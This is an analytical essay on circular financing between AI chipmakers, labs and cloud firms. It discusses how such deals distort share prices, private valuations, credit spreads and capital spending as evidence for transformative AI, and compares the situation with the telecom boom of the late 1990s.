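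A supplier may also know its customer better than a bank does. Nvidia sees what a lab orders and how its engineers use the chips. Before investing in Safe Superintelligence, Nvidia obtained "rare access" to the lab's secret research. If a customer fails, a chipmaker can find another user for the hardware more easily than a bank can.

High profit margins make suppliers more willing to sell on credit to risky customers. Suppose a customer has a 40% chance of failing and paying nothing. A bank that lends it $100 would have to charge 67% interest to break even. A chipmaker that sells it $100 of chips on credit expects to receive $60 for goods that cost $25 to supply. The sale can make business sense even if the chipmaker isn't trying to inflate its sales. It stops making sense when chips are scarce, because another customer would pay the full $100 in cash. Scarcity and high margins therefore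 can't both explain the same sale, unless the shortage is of buildings and power rather than chips.

The customer can gain from the supplier's success too. AMD needed a leading lab to show that its chips could handle the most demanding work, and the warrants gave OpenAI a reason to do so. For Nvidia, the exclusive rights to the Ohio site keep AMD's chips, and any that OpenAI designs itself, out of most of a very large data centre. Keeping out rivals is an ordinary commercial motive, but it benefits Nvidia more than anyone who wants cheap computing.

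Kress also argued that Nvidia is not making loans and that independent capital underwrites each deal separately, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Nvidia has lined up Apollo, BlackRock and other large investors behind a plan to raise more than $500 billion. Outside lenders have a strong reason to scrutinize a deal if they lose money when the customer fails. They have much less reason if Nvidia has promised to cover the loss, because they then mainly need to know whether Nvidia will be able to pay.

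### What worries regulators

According to Quartz, the BIS's 2026 annual report says that firms often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, and warns that they may pledge the same asset several times. For example, a cloud company could borrow from one lender against its chips and from another against a customer contract that it can fulfil only with those chips. Each lender would think it had good security. If the company failed, the first lender would take the chips and the second would be left with a contract that nobody could carry out.

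The Federal Reserve's count of leases, contracts and guarantees makes up for some of this poor disclosure.

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share valuations "appear stretched", particularly for technology firms focused on AI, and that a sharp fall had become more likely, according to SiliconANGLE's *New reports add to concerns about potential AI bubble* (2025). Bloomberg and NBC News published investigations of circular deals the same week, but the Bank's warning would hold even if there were no such deals. Circular deals could make a fall more damaging. If AMD's share price missed its targets, OpenAI would lose part of the discount on its chips. A fall in AI shares would also reduce the value of Nvidia's investments while its customers were finding it harder to raise money elsewhere.

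Nvidia's losses would also tend to come at the same time. Nvidia would have to pay OpenAI's rent in Ohio only if OpenAI defaulted, which would be most likely when demand for AI was weak and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. Nvidia might then also have to pay for capacity that its cloud partners could not rent out. Telecom equipment makers took a similar risk when they lent to their customers in the late 1990s.

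According to The State of AI, Nvidia's August filing includes a promise by OpenAI to reimburse Nvidia for payments under the guarantee, and several news outlets cited it as a reason for calm. The promise would help Nvidia if OpenAI missed a few payments and then recovered, but if OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia would have to claim the money alongside OpenAI's other creditors.

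## How does circular financing distort each signal?

A supplier that pays for part of its own sales makes several prices harder to interpret. In a variant of the earlier invented deal, a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends $9 billion of that money on chips that cost the chipmaker $2.7 billion to make.

### The supplier's shares

Accountants treat the share purchase as an investment, so it doesn't reduce the chipmaker's profit. The chip sale adds $6.3 billion to profit, before tax and overheads. But the chipmaker has paid out $12.7 billion and received $9 billion, so it has $3.7 billion less cash.

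An investor who expects the $6.3 billion to recur every year and pays 25 times earnings will value it at about $157 billion. An investor who expects only one sale will conclude that the chipmaker has swapped $3.7 billion for a stake in the lab. The chipmaker is $6.3 billion better off if the stake is worth the full $10 billion, and $3.7 billion worse off if the lab fails.

The chipmaker would have to invest another $10 billion to repeat the profit next year, unless the lab had found enough paying customers by then. So the profit lasts only if there is outside demand for AI, which is what an observer hoped to learn from the share price.

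In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economics writer Smith (2025) distinguishes this kind of vendor financing from *round-tripping*, in which two firms secretly buy from each other to inflate their revenue. Round-tripping is illegal, and neither firm needs what it buys. AI labs want the chips, and the big deals are public, so investors can adjust for them.

An observer can misread a share price even if investors see through circular profit. Suppose a chipmaker reports a profit of $10 billion, of which $2 billion is circular, and its shares are worth $250 billion. The shares appear to sell for 25 times profit, but investors who exclude the circular part are paying about 31 times the profit they expect to last. With a required return of 10% and steady growth, a multiple of 25 implies growth of 6% a year and a multiple of 31 implies 6.8%. An observer who uses the reported profit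 would therefore underestimate the growth that investors expect. If the circular profit had fooled investors, the observer would overestimate outside demand instead.

Defenders of the deals reply that the circular part is small. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, written in October 2025, estimated that one gigawatt of data centres for OpenAI would bring Nvidia about $35 billion, or 13% of the revenue that analysts then expected for 2026. Nvidia might invest $10 billion in OpenAI in return, or 3.7% of that revenue. The distortion is 3.7% if OpenAI could have raised the other $25 billion without Nvidia's backing, and 13% if it could not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar defence in January 2026, calling Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave "a small percentage" of the money CoreWeave would have to raise.

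The share has grown since UBS's estimate. Nvidia's net purchases of private shareholdings equalled 17% of its revenue in the six months to late July 2026, up from 1% a year earlier. Even if all that money came back as orders and investors mistook it for outside demand, Nvidia's shares would be overvalued by only about a fifth. That would add just under 4 percentage points a year to the growth that a five-year reverse valuation implies.

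Circular sales distort recent growth more than the level of revenue. Nvidia's revenue rose by about 96% between those two half-years, or by 63% if we subtract the share purchases from revenue in both periods. That subtraction overcorrects, because some of the money went to firms that buy little from Nvidia. But a circular share that rises from 1% to 17% inflates growth, while a steady 17% would not, and investors in a boom often extrapolate growth.

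### Do investors see through the deals?

On Monday 27 July 2026, investors could trade Nvidia's shares on reports that the company might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centre and finance $350 billion of chip purchases. At a 75% gross margin, those chips would bring Nvidia about $262 billion of gross profit. Investors who treated supplier-financed sales like any others should have welcomed the news, unless they already expected the sales.

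Investors clearly did not multiply the new profit by 25 when pricing Nvidia's shares. The 4.5% morning fall that Axios reported grew to nearly 5% by the close, at $196.51, cutting Nvidia's value by about $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*. The yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose to a record 0.82% of the amount insured.

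The expected cost of the guarantee also looks too small to explain the fall. If OpenAI had a 30% chance of defaulting, and Nvidia then had to pay half of the $250 billion, the expected cost would be $37.5 billion. Investors may have taken the guarantee as bad news about demand, since a customer with plenty of willing lenders would not need one. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, called it "a reminder of funding strain". If so, investors not only saw through the accounting but also inferred that the customer was weak.

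But this is one day's trading, and other news arrived at the same time. Late on the previous Friday Nvidia had announced a Korean partnership that it valued at more than $500 billion, and on the Monday it announced the Safe Superintelligence deal. If Nvidia's yearly volatility is about 40%, its shares would fall by 5% or more on about six days a year without any special cause. The shares also recovered quickly. On 10 August they traded at $219.01 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package*), which was 11% above the July close and four days before reporters learned that the guarantee had shrunk. Either the worry had faded, or other good news had outweighed it.

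The shares were down 2.2% on 10 August, on news that Apollo, Blackstone and other large investors might supply $500 billion. Outside money should have eased any worry about circularity, but the people who described the talks could not say which projects the package would fund or whether the money was new.

Investors had reacted differently a year earlier. Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on the day it announced its letter of intent with OpenAI in September 2025, and AMD's rose about 24% on the day of its own OpenAI deal two weeks later. Investors may have been fooled, or they may have learned something real about demand for chips. The reversal since then suggests that they have become more wary, or that they dislike guarantees more than share purchases.

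These episodes show how prices responded to news, but they can't show whether the price before the news was already too high because of earlier circular deals.

Investors also need to know how much revenue is circular before they can subtract it. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Suppose two chipmakers each report a profit of $10 billion. One has $4 billion of circular profit and the other has none, but investors know only the average, so they subtract $2 billion from each. At 25 times earnings, they value each firm at $200 billion. The correct values are $150 billion and $250 billion, so only the combined value is right. In that case, a forecast based on a broad group of AI shares would be better than one based on a single firm.

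### Private valuations

In the invented deal, the chipmaker spends $10 billion on the lab's shares and gets $6.3 billion back as profit. Each dollar it invests therefore costs it 37 cents. More generally,

net cost per dollar = 1 − (part spent with the investor × profit margin × chance that the sales are extra)

which here is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.37. Sales are extra if they would not have happened without the investment.

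Journalists calculate a private firm's valuation by multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares. If the chipmaker's $10 billion buys 2% of the lab, the reported valuation is $500 billion. But the chipmaker has given up only $3.7 billion for its 2%, so the purchase makes sense even if it believes the whole lab is worth only $185 billion. It may believe the lab is worth far more, but we can't tell from the price.

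The correction matters a lot for a forecast of transformative AI. Suppose that the lab is worth $100 billion if AI develops in an ordinary way and $2 trillion if AI transforms the economy, and that a dollar is worth the same in both futures.

| Chance that the chip sales are extra | Net cost per dollar invested | Lowest value of the lab that justifies the price | Implied probability of transformation |
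|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $500 billion | 21% |
| 50% | $0.69 | $343 billion | 13% |
| 100% | $0.37 | $185 billion | 4% |

The top row applies if the lab would have bought the chips anyway, or if chips are so scarce that another customer would have paid the same for them. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* points out that OpenAI was likely to buy more Nvidia equipment with or without Nvidia's money, which suggests the upper rows fit that deal better. Labs also spend much of their money on staff and on computing from other firms. If the lab spent only 30% of the investment on the chipmaker's products, the net cost would be at least 79 cents.

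*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes cloud companies as declaring the labs' valuations themselves, because the same firm sets the price of a funding round and earns revenue when the lab spends the money. Its example is Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $4.1 billion in April 2022 to $15 billion after Amazon's first investment in September 2023, and to $18.5 billion by February 2024. But when Anthropic listed in November 2026, most of the money came from public investors who had no computing to sell it, and they valued it at about $1.5 trillion, some 80 times the February 2024 figure. Amazon may have had a reason to overpay, but judged by the public price, it underpaid. That price still depends on how well investors can judge Anthropic's revenue, but it needs no correction for a supplier's profit margin.

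Suppliers see more of what the labs are doing than outsiders do, so a supplier's stake might be better evidence than an outsider's. Morningstar thinks Nvidia has a very good view of where AI innovation is heading. But a low net cost gives a supplier reason to invest even when what it knows is discouraging.

Suppose a $1 stake in a lab will be worth either $2 or nothing, with equal chances as far as the public knows. An outside fund and the chipmaker have each studied the lab and reached a verdict that is right 80% of the time, so the chance of success is 80% after a good verdict and 20% after a bad one. The fund pays the full dollar, so it needs a chance of at least 50% and invests only after a good verdict. Anyone who sees it invest can raise their estimate from 50% to 80%. The chipmaker pays 37 cents, so it needs a chance of only 18.5%. It invests after either verdict, so the public learns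 nothing from its investment.

If the chipmaker's verdicts were right 90% of the time, an unfavorable verdict would leave a 10% chance of success, and the chipmaker would refuse to invest. Its stake would then be very informative. So a stake is informative if the supplier knows enough to turn down an otherwise profitable sale and sometimes does so. Outsiders rarely hear about the deals that suppliers turned down.

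### Guaranteed debt

A guarantee protects lenders if the project they are financing fails, so the interest rate no longer reflects that project's risk. Suppose an AI company that rents a data centre has an 8% chance of defaulting each year, and the chipmaker that guarantees its rent has a 0.5% chance. If lenders recover 40% after a default, they would want a spread of 4.8 percentage points without the guarantee. With full cover, they lose money only if both firms default, so they need at most 0.3 points. The usual calculation divides the spread by the share of the loan lost in a default, here 0.6, and would put the tenant's yearly chance of default at 0.5%, a sixteenth of the true figure.

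Partial guarantees, such as Nvidia's for the Ohio site, lie between these extremes. An observer would have to read the contract to know how much of the spread still reflects OpenAI.

The debt's price also reflects problems at the guarantor. On 25 November the rating agency S&P warned that it would very probably lower Nvidia's AA rating, because Huang's departure as chief executive and later return had raised concerns about how the firm was run. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 7%, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade* (Morales, 2026) quotes S&P's concern that board members "may have compromised their independence". A downgrade would make Nvidia's guarantees slightly less valuable to lenders, although OpenAI's prospects and the demand for AI had not changed.

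Some of the lost information reappears in the price of the guarantor's debt. July's record price for insuring Nvidia's debt implies a default probability of up to 1.4% a year, assuming lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed. But that figure covers everything that could go wrong at Nvidia, including its boardroom disputes, and Nvidia's ordinary profits are large enough to hide most changes in any one customer's prospects.

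Debt without a guarantee is a more useful signal. According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles own the riskier parts of data-centre debt. These lenders have more reason to study the tenant. 樊 reports that since the spring, spreads on the bonds of financially strong firms have changed little, while those on riskier firms' bonds have risen slightly. We would expect this pattern if guarantees were holding down the price of risk for part of the market while lenders grew more worried about the rest. It is weak evidence, though, because most issuers of risky bonds have nothing to do with AI.

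A spread can also stay low because lenders can't tell where the losses would fall. Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that this opacity could make a sell-off worse. In that case, spreads would give little warning of a disappointment in AI and then widen sharply after it.

### Compute contracts

The size of a contract depends on the price as well as the demand the customer expects, and a supplier's support lowers the price. The customer in the earlier example pays $1 for capacity that earns $2 if demand arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so it needs a 50% chance of demand to justify a take-or-pay contract. If the supplier gives back 20 cents in cash or shares, a 40% chance is enough.

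AMD's warrants for OpenAI are a more complicated subsidy, worth $16 billion for each gigawatt of chips if AMD's shares reach $600. UBS estimated that Nvidia earns about $35 billion from each gigawatt. If AMD charges the same, the warrants are worth up to 46 cents per dollar of chips. A guaranteed discount of that size would lower the chance of demand needed to justify buying the chips from 50% to 27%. But AMD's shares would probably reach $600 only in an AI boom, when OpenAI's computing would be profitable anyway. If the warrants pay out only when demand arrives, the chance needed is 41%. A subsidy that depends on success therefore distorts the signal less than cash does.

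A discount also makes customers want more equipment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a firm's output rises with the cube root of its equipment, so a 20% fall in the price of equipment makes a firm want 40% more of it. If reporters valued the order at the list price, the order would look 40% larger even though the customer's forecast of demand had not changed.

Headline figures can also add together purchases in opposite directions. Nvidia values its partnership with the Korean conglomerate SK Group at more than $500 billion. Huang said this includes both Nvidia's purchases of SK's memory chips and SK's purchases of Nvidia supercomputers. If each side bought $250 billion from the other, the headline figure would be $500 billion, but the net payment between them would be zero. Each firm would still need outside customers for what it made with the other's products.

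Suppliers also have some reason not to oversell. Morningstar concedes that Nvidia could push chips onto a customer to meet a quarterly revenue target, but notes that Nvidia has promised to pay for any capacity CoreWeave can't rent out. However, Nvidia would book the revenue this year and might not pay for the empty capacity for several years, which weakens the deterrent. Tully (2025) describes Nvidia as shaping demand for its own chips by helping to fund the buyers. When it does so, the size of a contract reflects both what the customer expects and the concessions the supplier was willing to make.

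### Treasury yields

Circular profits don't affect the payments on government bonds, but heavy borrowing by AI firms can raise those bonds' yields, regardless of what anyone believes about transformative AI. The largest technology firms used to pay for their buildings out of spare cash. UBS expected the four biggest to have $203 billion left over in 2025 after capital spending. By August 2026, S&P Global Ratings expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend more than their operations brought in, in both 2026 and 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026).

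Research on the Georgia Senate runoff allows a rough estimate of how much this might raise yields. It suggests that an extra percentage point of government debt relative to GDP raises long-term yields by about 0.03 to 0.05 points. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing, about 3.4% of US GDP. If that debt affected yields as much as government debt does, it would have raised them by 0.10 to 0.17 points. Someone who attributed that rise to investors' beliefs about AI would infer a 3% to 5% probability of transformative AI within 30 years, even if investors saw no chance of it.

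That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline yield, and it is consistent with MSCI's doubt that AI borrowing explains much of this year's rise. It would matter more if borrowing continued until AI debt reached 10% of GDP, which would raise yields by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and make the false probability 9% to 14%. Both estimates leave out private loans and assume that AI firms' debt adds to total borrowing, though some of it probably replaces other investment.

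Circular share purchases put less pressure on interest rates than their headline size suggests. Of the chipmaker's $10 billion, $6.3 billion returns to it as profit, so that part doesn't have to come from other people's savings. Guarantees put more pressure on rates because they can let a developer borrow tens of billions from outside lenders. A shift from share purchases to guarantees, like Nvidia's this summer, would therefore increase circular financing's effect on Treasury yields.

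### Capital spending

Wachter and Wachter's factor of 2.7 reflects the demand that managers at five firms expect. Part of that demand comes from labs that those firms or their suppliers have funded.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the spending depends on circular financing, so suppose it is 20%. Spending from 2024 to 2027 then falls from $2,452 billion to $1,962 billion, and the formula gives

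(1,962/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.2

The result falls by only 17%, less than the cut in spending, because part of the formula doesn't depend on spending. But the scenarios Wachter and Wachter built on it change much more, because any further boom in them is the same size as the first. In their figures, AI adds to GDP roughly in proportion to the rise in its productivity, so we can recalculate the GDP gain for each cut.

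| Spending removed | Productivity factor | Added GDP by 2030 with no further boom | Average over all three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 4% | 15% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 2% | 8% |

A 20% distortion in spending therefore reduces the average gain by about two-fifths. Circular financing is a bigger problem for observers who care most about the extreme scenarios, as forecasters of transformative AI usually do, than for those who want to know whether AI will be a large industry.

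There are two reasons to think a 20% cut is too harsh. First, the five firms paid for most of their equipment with their own money, and a manager who expects a subsidised lab to fail has little reason to build data centres for it. Second, the sample leaves out xAI and smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave, several of which depend on Nvidia's support. Including those firms would raise the spending to $843 billion in 2026 and $1,223 billion in 2027, and the factor to about 2.9. The 2.7 therefore already excludes the part of the industry where circular financing probably matters most.

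### Why agreement between signals counts for less

Circular financing can make high share prices, high private valuations, low spreads, large contracts and heavy capital spending misleading in related ways. When all five point the same way, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

For nearly every signal, it matters whether the lab would have bought the chips without the chipmaker's money. If it would have, the chipmaker's revenue reflects real demand and the lab's valuation needs no correction. If not, the same $10 billion inflates the chipmaker's profit, the lab's valuation, the size of the contract and the cloud company's reason to build. A bad surprise would spread in the same way. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that lower private valuations could hurt hiring, supplier contracts and demand from start-ups, even if direct losses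 were limited.

Statisticians have a simple rule for this. Suppose there are n signals, each equal to the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, and any two of them have correlation c. The variance of their average is then

variance of one error × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With unrelated errors, c is zero and the average of five signals has a fifth of the variance of one. With linked errors, the average is only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent signals, which is

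effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

For five signals with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent signals is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more signals with the same correlation would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, here 1.25.

Suppose each signal alone would double the odds that transformative AI is coming soon. Five independent signals would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. If the signals are linked and their errors follow bell curves, they multiply the odds by 2 raised to the effective number of independent signals. The table starts from a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9.

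| Correlation between errors | Effective number of signals | Odds multiply by | Probability rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18% |

An observer who ignored a correlation of 0.8 between the signals would be nearly four times as confident as the evidence justifies. Even a correlation of 0.2 cuts the effective number of signals by almost half.

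The 0.8 correlation is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. It has to describe only the signals' errors, because accurate signals ought to agree. On 27 July Nvidia's shares fell while the cost of insuring its debt rose, which shows that the two markets respond to the same news, but not that their errors are correlated. The correlation would be lower if investors corrected for circular deals in some markets and not others.

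A single signal from outside the circle adds more evidence than several from within it. If a sixth signal also doubled the odds but its errors were unrelated to those of the other five, the six together would multiply the odds by 4.6 instead of 2.3, and the probability would reach 34%. Treasury yields come closest to being such a signal, since AI borrowing has probably distorted them only a little so far. But they don't clearly point towards transformative AI, and around the releases of new models they moved in the opposite direction to the simple theory's prediction.

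## Can high prices bring about the future they predict?

Circular financing makes AI asset prices harder to interpret, but the money still pays for chips and data centres. If those speed up AI progress, a forecast that was too optimistic at first could become more accurate because investors acted on it. The investor George Soros (2014) calls this feedback *reflexivity* in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*. He contrasts "It is raining", which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you", which can change the listener's feelings and, through the response, the speaker's. AI investors' forecasts are closer to "I love you" than those of orange juice traders, whose forecasts of rain and frost could not change the weather.

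In Soros's account, a bubble needs a real trend and a misconception that reinforces it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit. Lenders treat high house prices as proof that their loans are safe, although prices are high partly because of their lending. When lenders stop lending, borrowers have to sell, and prices fall faster than they rose. The theory is hard to test because Soros also says a boom can end early at any stage, which makes the theory fit nearly any price chart.

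*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews a more testable version of this idea, in which share prices change what firms do even when investors are only trading with each other and no money reaches the firm. Managers may learn from the price and, for instance, cancel a takeover that investors dislike. They may also respond to it because their pay depends on it, or follow it irrationally. The review leaves aside the route that matters most for AI, in which a high price lets a firm raise money cheaply by selling new shares or borrowing.

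The evidence on ordinary firms is mixed. A 1990 study discussed by Bond and colleagues found that when a firm's share returns over three years were one standard deviation above normal, its investment growth was 31% higher, compared with average growth of 48% over such a period. But share prices explained little beyond what sales and cash flow already explained. Bond and colleagues reply that prices can still be useful, just as a pilot's instruments seldom show him anything he can't see through the window but occasionally let him avoid a crash. A 2003 study found that investment followed share prices more closely at firms short of capital, which supports the idea that high share prices increase investment by making funding cheaper. That pattern disappeared when later researchers corrected for measurement error.

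### From share prices to AI progress

For AI, the loop is that companies use high share prices to raise money, spend the money on computing power, use that to build better models, and earn profits that justify the prices.

If Anthropic had listed at half its $83 share price, it would have had to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, or buy less computing. Until recently, the big cloud companies depended less on investors because they paid for data centres mostly out of profits. Share prices can still influence them through their managers. Bond and colleagues describe models in which managers who care about the share price pursue the strategy that investors expect, even when their own information favours a different one. If that happens at the cloud companies, their capital spending partly reflects what shareholders believe, which makes it weaker evidence of what managers believe.

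Extra money buys extra chips only if someone can make and power them. Suppose investors give AI firms 50% more to spend, but suppliers can deliver only 20% more computing that year. The price of computing then rises by 25%, and the rest of the extra money becomes suppliers' profit.

High share prices could lead to better models sooner by funding more computing. Suppose transformative AI needs about 1,000 times as much computing as labs use now, and the amount they use doubles every year. Transformative AI would then arrive in ten years. If high share prices make the amount 50% larger every year than it would otherwise be, it arrives only seven months sooner. If they raise yearly growth from 2-fold to 2.5-fold and keep it there, it arrives 2.4 years sooner. Investors would therefore have to stay enthusiastic for years to change the date much. The effect would be smaller if progress also depends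 on ideas that more funding can't speed up.

Better models attract customers, but competition between labs may pass most of the gain on to them rather than leave it as profit. In that case, the technology would arrive and the high share prices that financed it would still fall.

We can combine the links into one number, the further rise in AI share prices that a 10% rise would justify through extra profits. Suppose it is 3%. That 3% leads to another 0.9%, and so on, for a total rise of 14.3%. If the number were 9%, the total would be 100%. A boom could sustain itself without other good news only if the number were 10% or more. Nobody has measured it for AI, but it is probably well below 10% because some money leaves the loop at every link. In that case, the loop would amplify good news but could not sustain a boom without it.

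Feedback can also make either of two prices an accurate forecast. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion now. A $100 billion data centre would raise its value to $250 billion, but the project fails unless investors supply the whole sum. If investors expect each other to contribute, they fund the project and the existing shares are worth $150 billion. If not, they hold back and the shares are worth $50 billion. A price of $150 billion therefore reflects what investors expect of one another, and it remains accurate only while those expectations last.

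Hype can also raise share prices without affecting AI progress. When Anthropic's shares rose from their low of $73.85 to $119.90 in little more than a week, the firm received none of the money, because shareholders were buying from each other. The rise would affect AI progress only if Anthropic later sold more shares, borrowed more easily or hired people with its stock. An observer can therefore check whether enthusiasm is reflexive by looking at whether firms raise and spend more money as prices rise.

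### The loop in reverse

A falling price normally attracts buyers, which slows the fall. Bond and colleagues describe a model in which this may not happen because the people who supply a firm's capital base their funding on its share price. Each sale then reduces the firm's funding and therefore its value, which gives other shareholders more reason to sell, as in a bank run. In another model, a trader with no information can profit by betting against a firm, because managers mistake the falling price for bad news and cancel a good project.

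A fall in share prices would make it more expensive for AI labs to raise money by selling shares or borrowing, just as support from AMD and Nvidia weakened. But the effect on computing would be delayed. Anthropic, for example, must pay $70.7 billion by September 2027 whatever its share price, and it has about $250 billion to pay with.

A crash could delay AI by more than the boom had sped it up. In the example above, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for four years and then stops growing for three, which would leave labs 1.7 years behind where they would have been if it had doubled every year.

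### Why a price can exceed everyone's own estimate

Reflexivity makes a high price more accurate, because the price helps bring about the future it predicts. Investors who plan to resell can have the opposite effect, as J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978.

Suppose a share will pay $150 if AI succeeds and $50 if it disappoints. Two groups of investors both put the chance of success at 50%, so either would pay $100 to keep the share for good. Next year, news will lead one group to raise its estimate to 70% and value the share at $120, and the other to lower its estimate to 30% and value it at $80. Nobody knows yet which group will be the optimists. An investor who buys today will next year either value the share at $120 herself or sell it for $120 to someone who does. So, ignoring interest, she will pay $120 now.

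An observer who inferred investors' beliefs from that price would conclude that they see a 70% chance of success, when every one of them sees 50%. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong extended the idea in 2003 with a model in which overconfident investors trust their own sources too much, which keeps them disagreeing and produces heavy trading along with the high price.

The result holds only if sceptics can't easily bet against the share. They could do so by *selling short*, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If short selling were free and safe, sceptics would do it until the price fell towards $100. But investors could trade only a small part of Anthropic's shares in its first weeks on the market, which probably made the shares expensive to borrow. Short sellers can also lose money by betting too early, even if they are right that the price will fall.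 In the industry crashes described earlier, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, and a short seller would have had to cover those losses before the crash.

*Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, argues that reflexivity gives sceptics another reason not to sell short. Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion and plans to spend $30 billion on a data centre. Most investors think the data centre will be worth what it costs. A sceptic knows that it will be worth only $10 billion, which would leave the firm worth $80 billion. She sells short, and her sales push the firm's market value down to $90 billion. The managers notice and cancel the project, so the firm is still worth $100 billion, and she loses money on the shares she sold for less. Knowing this, she may never sell. Someone with good news has the opposite incentive,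 because buying encourages a good project and makes the shares worth more. Bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly than good news.

Observers can't easily tell how much of a price is resale value. Han (2018) notes in lecture slides that economists have many tests for bubbles but the results are inconclusive.

### The telecom boom

Investors in the late 1990s paid for an enormous communications network because they expected the internet to transform the economy. They were right about the internet, so the telecom boom of 1996 to 2002 is a good test of what high prices can bring about.

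The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that spending on telecom equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000 and fell by 24% in 2001. Equipment makers financed part of this spending themselves. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that Lucent, the largest North American manufacturer, committed $8.1 billion to its customers, or 24% of a year's revenue. Nortel extended $3.1 billion, and Cisco promised $2.4 billion in loans.

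Many of the borrowers were young local phone companies, and 47 of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Lucent had committed $2 billion to one, Winstar, and wrote off $700 million when it failed. In 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts, or 43% of its total commitments. But lost sales hurt it far more than bad loans did, since its yearly revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002.

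#### Doubling every hundred days

Much of the building relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The claim came from UUNet, the internet arm of the phone company WorldCom, which was still making a version of it in 2000, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that US traffic grew that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and roughly doubled each year before and after. The last column of the table applies the hundred-day claim to the paper's 1997 estimate.

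| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 31,000 to 50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 390,000 to 630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 4.9 million to 7.9 million |

Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each American user would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could carry. The same check is useful for AI. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for five years, it would reach about $150 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output.

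Many experts knew that the claim was false. Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, reports that veterans at large networks later told him they had been sure by the late 1990s but had not said so publicly. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. One firm feared that customers would think it was losing market share. Others found the claim useful when they asked their bosses for money. These engineers were not gullible, and their knowledge stayed out of prices because nobody gained by sharing it. By contrast, *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls gullibility the main cause of bubbles.

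The boom also seemed to confirm the claim. Networks ran short of capacity in 1997 and then expanded very quickly, and people took that expansion as evidence that traffic was growing rapidly too. They mistook the industry's own spending for demand, as investors do when they count circular sales as outside demand.

The extra capacity created much less traffic than people expected. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. It announced that afternoon usage had quickly risen to nearly the new limit, but its records show traffic grew by less than a third. On weekdays the share of capacity in use fell from almost 60% to about 35%.

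#### After the crash

Estimates of how much of the network people were using varied widely. The bank Merrill Lynch put it at 3% of US capacity in 2001 and 10.7% in 2002, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*. The consultancy TeleChoice called the glut largely a myth and found 63% of the major routes it studied at or near capacity, according to eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast*. Both could be roughly right. A fibre carries traffic only once its owner has "lit" it by attaching equipment, so the lit fibres on a route could be nearly full while most of the glass beside them was dark. Wired quoted an estimate that carriers had lit only about 11% of the fibre between major cities. (Tunguz's figure of under 0.002% appears to count what the glass could carry with much better equipment.)

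Prices are better evidence of a glut. Wired's source estimated that the price of bandwidth on long-distance routes had fallen by more than 90% in four years. Traffic kept growing at close to its old rate. If traffic doubled every year for four years while the price fell by 90%, carriers would have handled 16 times as much traffic for 1.6 times the revenue.

Even a firm with the right forecast could fail. Global Crossing planned its transatlantic cable on the correct assumption that demand would double each year. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get cable, ships and permits, but rivals who expected much faster growth built anyway, and the competition helped to ruin the company.

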